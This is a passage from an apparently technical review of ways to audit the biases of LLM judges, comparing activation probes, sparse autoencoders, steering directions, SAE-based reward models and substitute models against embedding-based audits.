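So no layer loses any information that affects the verdict, whereas embeddings might. *X* also includes the order of the responses, so the activations can reveal a position bias that embeddings of the responses can't.

The equation covers all the vectors at a layer together. A single vector must contain everything only at the end, at the token just before the verdict, and that vector may contain little besides the verdict itself. In an extreme case, its only useful content would be +1 for response A and −1 for response B. This would predict every choice, with an AUC of 1, without showing whether a date or a bulleted list affected the judge's choice. Earlier layers contain the reasons, but these are spread over hundreds of tokens and mixed with much else. The auditor has to choose the right layer and tokens, and an SAE trained there still has to learn a unit for the property.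 The SAE can miss small differences, as it does with embeddings.

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) gives a rough idea of which layers to try. In 41 open-weight judges, they copied activations from one run into another, one layer at a time, and looked for the earliest layer at which this reliably changed the verdict. The median was 58% of the way through the model (layer 23 of 40), but the verdict could be read from the activations only at about 91% (layer 36 of 40). The estimates come from only ten depths and a few pairs per judge, but they suggest that an auditor should look for reasons in the middle layers or earlier. When a judge scored one answer at a time, the decision formed much later, at 90% to 100% of the depth.

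A common shortcut for finding a model's important components is to rank them by how much each one adds directly to the output. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that this ranking had a correlation of only 0.31 with the effect of removing each component. The shortcut missed 82% of the biased effect, which passed through other components before reaching the output.

### Information that the judge doesn't use

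Activations can also mislead an auditor in the opposite way from embeddings, because they can contain information that doesn't affect the verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram separate three claims: that a probe can read a property from the activations, that changing the activations changes the verdict, and that the judge used the property to decide. They give evidence for the first two but not the third.

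Their main experiment used the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, where the response that looks better is the worse one. The verdicts of 50 judges agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time. A probe trained on the same judges' activations to predict those labels was right 84.6% of the time. Part of the probe's accuracy came from length, because the shorter response is usually the correct choice on this benchmark. After they removed the influence of length, position and other surface features, the probe was still right 68.6% of the time, compared with 50.7% with shuffled labels.

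On other benchmarks, the gain was sometimes much smaller:

| Benchmark | Accuracy using length alone | Judges' verdicts | Probe on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 68.4% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar (adversarial) | 80% | 45.6% | 84.6% |
| LMArena | 59% | 61.6% | 63.1% |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 54.5% | 54.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 58.2% | 55.5% |

The probe helped most where length predicted the human label, which is where a judge's length bias is most harmful. The probe gave no advantage on two sets of answers that judges scored one at a time.

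These probes predict what people prefer, but an audit has to explain what the judge prefers. A probe might detect invented citations from a judge's activations with an AUC of 0.95, while the judge still chooses the response with citations every time. An auditor who looked only at the probe would wrongly conclude that the judge rejects invented citations.

Changing the activations is a better test. Mukherjee and Sitaram switched off the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) most responsible for position bias. This reduced the bias by 33% to 54%, while switching off random heads reduced it by about 3%. They also found a direction for length in each judge's activations. Removing it changed their measure of length bias from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight overcorrection, but didn't improve agreement with human labels. An embedding-based audit can't include this kind of test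 because the judge never uses the embedding.

### Directions for known biases

*Inside the Unfair Judge* examines seven biases by editing responses without changing their facts or logic. Adding a note that 87% of reviewers found the response unhelpful lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores by an average of 1.56 points on a scale from 1 to 10. A note that 92% found the response helpful also lowered them, but by less. The study covered seven judges but analysed activations in only three: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B.

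The first of the paper's three main findings is that each bias moves the activations along only a few directions, about three to five per bias at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B. These directions differ between biases and become clearer in deeper layers. They also lie away from the main axes of variation. The axes that account for over 80% of the variance didn't separate edited responses from originals, although the paper also reports that PCA shows the same clusters as its other plots. If the directions contribute little variance, an SAE trained on ordinary judging inputs may have no unit for them.

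Second, these directions affect the scores. In tests on three biases, adding the direction for a bias to the activations for an unedited response lowered its score as the edit would have, and subtracting it from the activations for an edited response brought the score back close to normal. The right direction had 2 to 2.5 times the effect of the direction for a different bias, which had 2.8 to 4.5 times the effect of a random direction. The right direction therefore had roughly 6 to 11 times the effect of a random one, a little less than the paper's claim of at least ten times. The paper also makes clear that a direction can be enough to change a score even if the judge doesn't normally use it to produce that score.

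Third, the directions help predict when an edit will lower a response's score by at least one point. A linear predictor had an AUC of 0.85 on familiar benchmarks and 0.82 on three new ones. A more flexible predictor's AUC fell from 0.93 on the familiar benchmarks to 0.75 on the new ones, so most of the extra patterns it had learned did not carry over. A language model that read the text had an AUC of 0.63, but it was not trained on the task, so this comparison is weak evidence about whether activations contain more than the text does.

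Removing a direction can also damage legitimate verdicts. *Breaking the Mirror* describes directions associated with a judge's preference for its own responses. Steering along them changed the outcome in up to 97% of biased cases but made legitimate verdicts unstable. The directions may therefore mix the bias with information that the judge should use.

All of this work starts with a bias the researchers already suspected. It can show where that bias lies and whether it affects the verdict, but finding unsuspected preferences requires a method such as an SAE.

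### A separate reader model

An auditor can also give the responses to a different language model, called a reader, and use an existing SAE trained on the reader's activations. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2026) used Llama 3.3 70B as the reader, with an SAE trained on its layer 50. The SAE has 65,536 units, compared with 32 in the judge audit, and about 61,500 of them already had descriptions.

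The SAE gives each token its own activations. Jiang and colleagues keep each unit's highest activation across the text, which produces one long vector. This largely avoids the dilution that weakens short cues in an embedding. If a unit for hedging activates at 4 on two tokens of a 400-token response and at 0 on the rest, its average is 0.02 but its maximum is 4.

The maximum loses other information. If a response already contains one hedge, a second may not change the vector. "Take ibuprofen, not aspirin" and "Take aspirin, not ibuprofen" get the same values for units that detect ibuprofen, aspirin and negation. To separate them, the SAE needs a more specific unit, such as one that detects a medicine the text advises against. Such a unit can exist because the reader's activations for "aspirin" depend on the words before it. For the same reason, "Yes, that is safe" would get different activations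 after different questions if an auditor put the user's prompt before the response.

Jiang and colleagues compared these vectors with ordinary embeddings, mainly from text-embedding-3-large, and found that the SAE captured properties other than topic better. When they searched for "model stuck in repetitive loop", the ordinary embeddings returned a text about loops, while the SAE returned a text that repeated itself. Across six collections of 10,000 texts, the SAE matched or beat the alternatives at finding texts with a given property, and it did best on chatbot data, which resembles its training data.

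They also grouped 1,000 solutions to school maths problems. Ordinary embeddings grouped them by subject, such as money or distance. After the researchers kept only the units related to reasoning, the SAE grouped the solutions by how they presented the steps, for example with "first" and "then" or with "so" and "since". These groups differ in style, so they don't show that the reader's features can detect a broken step.

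To use the method on a judge, the auditor would subtract one response's vector from the other's in each pair and test which units predict the verdicts. With 65,536 units and a 5% significance level, about 3,300 would appear to predict the verdicts by chance even if the judge had no preferences. A Bonferroni correction would lower the significance threshold to 0.0000008, so the auditor would do better to select promising units using some of the pairs and test only those units on the rest.

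Even a large SAE can lack features an audit needs. Goodfire, the company that trained this one, removed many features related to harmful content, which Jiang and colleagues think may explain the missing descriptions. Those features could matter for studying how a judge treats refusals. The guarantee about the judge's own activations also doesn't apply to those of a separate reader model. If the reader lacks the judge's information that a date is wrong, its activations may not mark the date as wrong.

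### SAEs inside reward models

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model called SARM, whose scores come entirely from SAE features. They trained an SAE on activations from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, taken at the last token of each sentence. They then discarded the later layers and calculated the score as

$$r = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

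where *z*ᵢ is the activation of feature *i* at the last token of the response and *w*ᵢ is its weight. Training on 80,000 preference pairs set the weights and adjusted the model's earlier layers, while the SAE stayed fixed.

A feature described as calculations and programming has a weight of +0.000801, and one for harmful actions and advice has a weight of −0.000877. If their activations were 20 and 5, they would contribute 0.0160 and −0.0044 to the score. An auditor can account for the whole score this way. In the judge audit, by contrast, the features were only modest predictors of the verdicts.

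The descriptions can still be wrong. One feature with a positive weight is described as ethical considerations, but one of its three example texts is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." The feature may partly respond to polite closing lines. If so, someone who relied on the description would overestimate how much weight the model gives to ethics.

The largest version of SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, slightly above GPT-4.1 at 72.3 and an established reward model based on Llama 8B at 71.8, so making the score transparent doesn't seem to require a loss of overall accuracy. The result fell to 68.4 when Zhang and colleagues replaced the SAE with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, and to 71.5 when they trained the SAE on all tokens instead of only those that end sentences. SARM scored only 68.5 on factuality, compared with 82.9 for GPT-4.1, so it's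 less convincing as a way to study how judges treat wrong answers.

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li et al., 2025) leaves the language model unchanged and trains only a small network on top of it. It takes the activations at the last token and selects 128 SAE units that are active more often for preferred responses and 128 that are active more often for rejected ones. It then measures how far the activations point in each unit's direction, and the network calculates the score from these 256 numbers. The measurement uses the original activations, so a weakly present property can still affect the score even when the SAE would have set its unit to zero.

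With Gemma-2-9B, SparseRM was more accurate on TruthfulQA than the four other kinds of reward model it was compared with, while training less than 1% as many parameters. But the training and test pairs both came from TruthfulQA, whose true answers tend to be longer and more hedged. Features for hedging could also have raised the score, so the result doesn't show that SparseRM's features detect truth. Its network can combine the 256 numbers in non-linear ways, which makes its scores harder to explain than SARM's.

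Both methods produce a new judge rather than explain an existing one. An auditor could adapt SARM by training it on the judge's verdicts instead of human preferences. The resulting model would take the full text as input, and each of its scores would be a sum of features. But it would only imitate the judge, so the auditor would still have to test each important feature by editing responses and rerunning the original judge on them.

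### Networks trained on the judge's verdicts

The network that Wedgwood and colleagues trained on the verdicts produced more predictive features than their SAE did. But these features come only partly from the judge, because the network's inputs were fixed text embeddings.

Suppose two responses differ only in a date and have the embeddings (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1). If the judge's choices depend on the date, the network can learn to multiply the second number by 100, which makes the difference easy to detect. If both embeddings are instead (10, 0), the network gives both responses the same score however long it trains. Training on the judge's verdicts can therefore only emphasise differences that the embeddings already contain. Fine-tuning the encoder avoids this limit, because the encoder takes the text itself as input.

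The network's last hidden layer has the same weakness as the last layer of a judge. It only has to contain enough information to predict the choice, so the separate reasons for the choice may already have merged there. This could be why so few of its features had a description that passed the fidelity test.

### Asking a language model to read the pairs

The most direct alternative uses written explanations instead of vectors. As in Inverse Constitutional AI, a language model reads pairs of responses along with the judge's choices and proposes reasons for those choices. The auditor then tests each reason on new pairs.

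On human preferences, Movva and colleagues' SAE did better than this method overall. Jiang and colleagues made a similar comparison, using their reader's SAE and a language model to look for differences between the responses of different chatbots. The SAE found larger differences on average, and the language model cost 2 to 8 times more. The SAE's cost advantage grows when the auditor compares several sets of responses, because the auditor can reuse the same vectors.

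They also tested whether each method could find a rare pattern. They hid ten texts with unusual combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis or baseball rules explained in slang, among 990 others. The SAE found the combinations, but the language model found them only sometimes, depending on the order of the texts.

These results favour the SAE, but the hidden patterns were combinations of topic, language and style, which SAEs detect well. The results don't show which method would find a preference that depends on wrong dates or invalid steps. The language model tended to suggest general qualities such as "flawed reasoning", while the SAE gave specific ones such as "asking clarifying question". For an audit of how a judge treats reasoning, the general suggestion might be more useful. The researchers mainly used Gemini 2.5 Flash, chosen for its low cost, so a stronger model might find more.

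A plausible explanation still needs to be tested on the judge, since most of GPT-4o's explanations failed the editing tests in He et al. An auditor who can use both methods can search the whole dataset with the SAE, which takes little compute, and have the language model read the pairs where the SAE's features predict the wrong verdict.

### Closed judges and substitute models

The weights of the three judges in the audit aren't public, so an outside auditor can't record or change the judges' activations. The developers could do this themselves, but others would have to study an open-weight substitute and hope it shares the judges' biases.

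The evidence for using another model as a substitute for the judge is mixed. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, all seven judges penalised negative cues, but the average drop was 0.94 points for Qwen3-14B and only 0.36 for GPT-4.1. The directions for each bias were only partly similar across the three models whose internal representations the researchers examined. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained probes on some judges and applied them to a different judge. This raised agreement with people by 8 percentage points on LLMBar but lowered it by 1 point on JudgeBench and 3 points on RewardBench 2. A substitute can therefore suggest which biases to look for, but can't show how strong they are in the original judge.

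High agreement between the two models isn't enough either. If a closed judge decides 2% of pairs by a bias that the substitute lacks, the two could still agree on at least 98% of pairs, but the substitute's activations would reveal nothing about how the bias works. Training the substitute on the closed judge's verdicts would help only if such pairs were common enough for it to learn the bias.

The auditor can still use the substitute to suggest preferences and then test them on the closed judge by editing responses, which requires only the judge's verdicts. Testing keeps the auditor from attributing the substitute's biases to the judge, but the auditor could miss biases that only the judge has.

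### SAEs compared with simple probes

SAEs still have weaknesses when the right activations are available. In Kantamneni and colleagues' comparison, simple probes generally did better than probes on SAE features, even when some training labels were wrong. On eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language, the SAE probes often generalised worse.

One of these tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". The units that best separated the two classes included one for mentions of living rooms, but also one for objects and materials in scientific experiments. Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank the units by relevance and removed the less relevant ones. This raised AUC on new texts by 0.024 and 0.052 in two of three tasks, but lowered it in the third. Descriptions can therefore help an auditor remove accidental features, though a unit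 that looks irrelevant may still be useful.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge another known problem, feature absorption, in which a general unit stays inactive on some relevant text because a more specific unit activates instead. For example, a unit for "recommends professional help" might not respond to "call an ambulance" if another unit covers ambulances. An audit would then underestimate how often responses recommend professional help, and could be wrong about how the judge treats such advice.

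SARM and SparseRM show that SAE features can support an accurate reward model, but the more relevant comparison for an audit is with a simple probe on the same activations. A probe trained on contrast pairs is the better choice for a property that the auditor can name, such as negation or an invented citation, so SAEs should be reserved for preferences that nobody has named.

### Blind spots in the descriptions

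Even a perfect feature needs a correct description, and the model that writes the description may miss the same things as the judge. Wedgwood and colleagues used gpt-5.1 both to judge responses and to describe the features, and tested the descriptions with gpt-5-mini, a model from the same company. If gpt-5.1 can't recognise an invented citation, it may describe a feature for invented citations as "refers to academic research". If gpt-5-mini can't recognise one either, the description could pass the fidelity test whenever the other response has no citations.

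The same problem can hide a feature for factual errors. Suppose a unit in a judge's activations responds to wrong statements about chemistry. A model that lacks the correct facts will probably describe the unit as "discusses chemical elements". This description would pass if most test pairs contained a wrong chemistry answer and an answer about something else.

Using a description model from another company helps only if that model has information the first one lacks. A better safeguard is to give the model verified facts along with the example pairs, and to include test pairs in which both responses are about the same subject but only one is wrong. The description "discusses chemical elements" would then fail because it fits both responses equally well.
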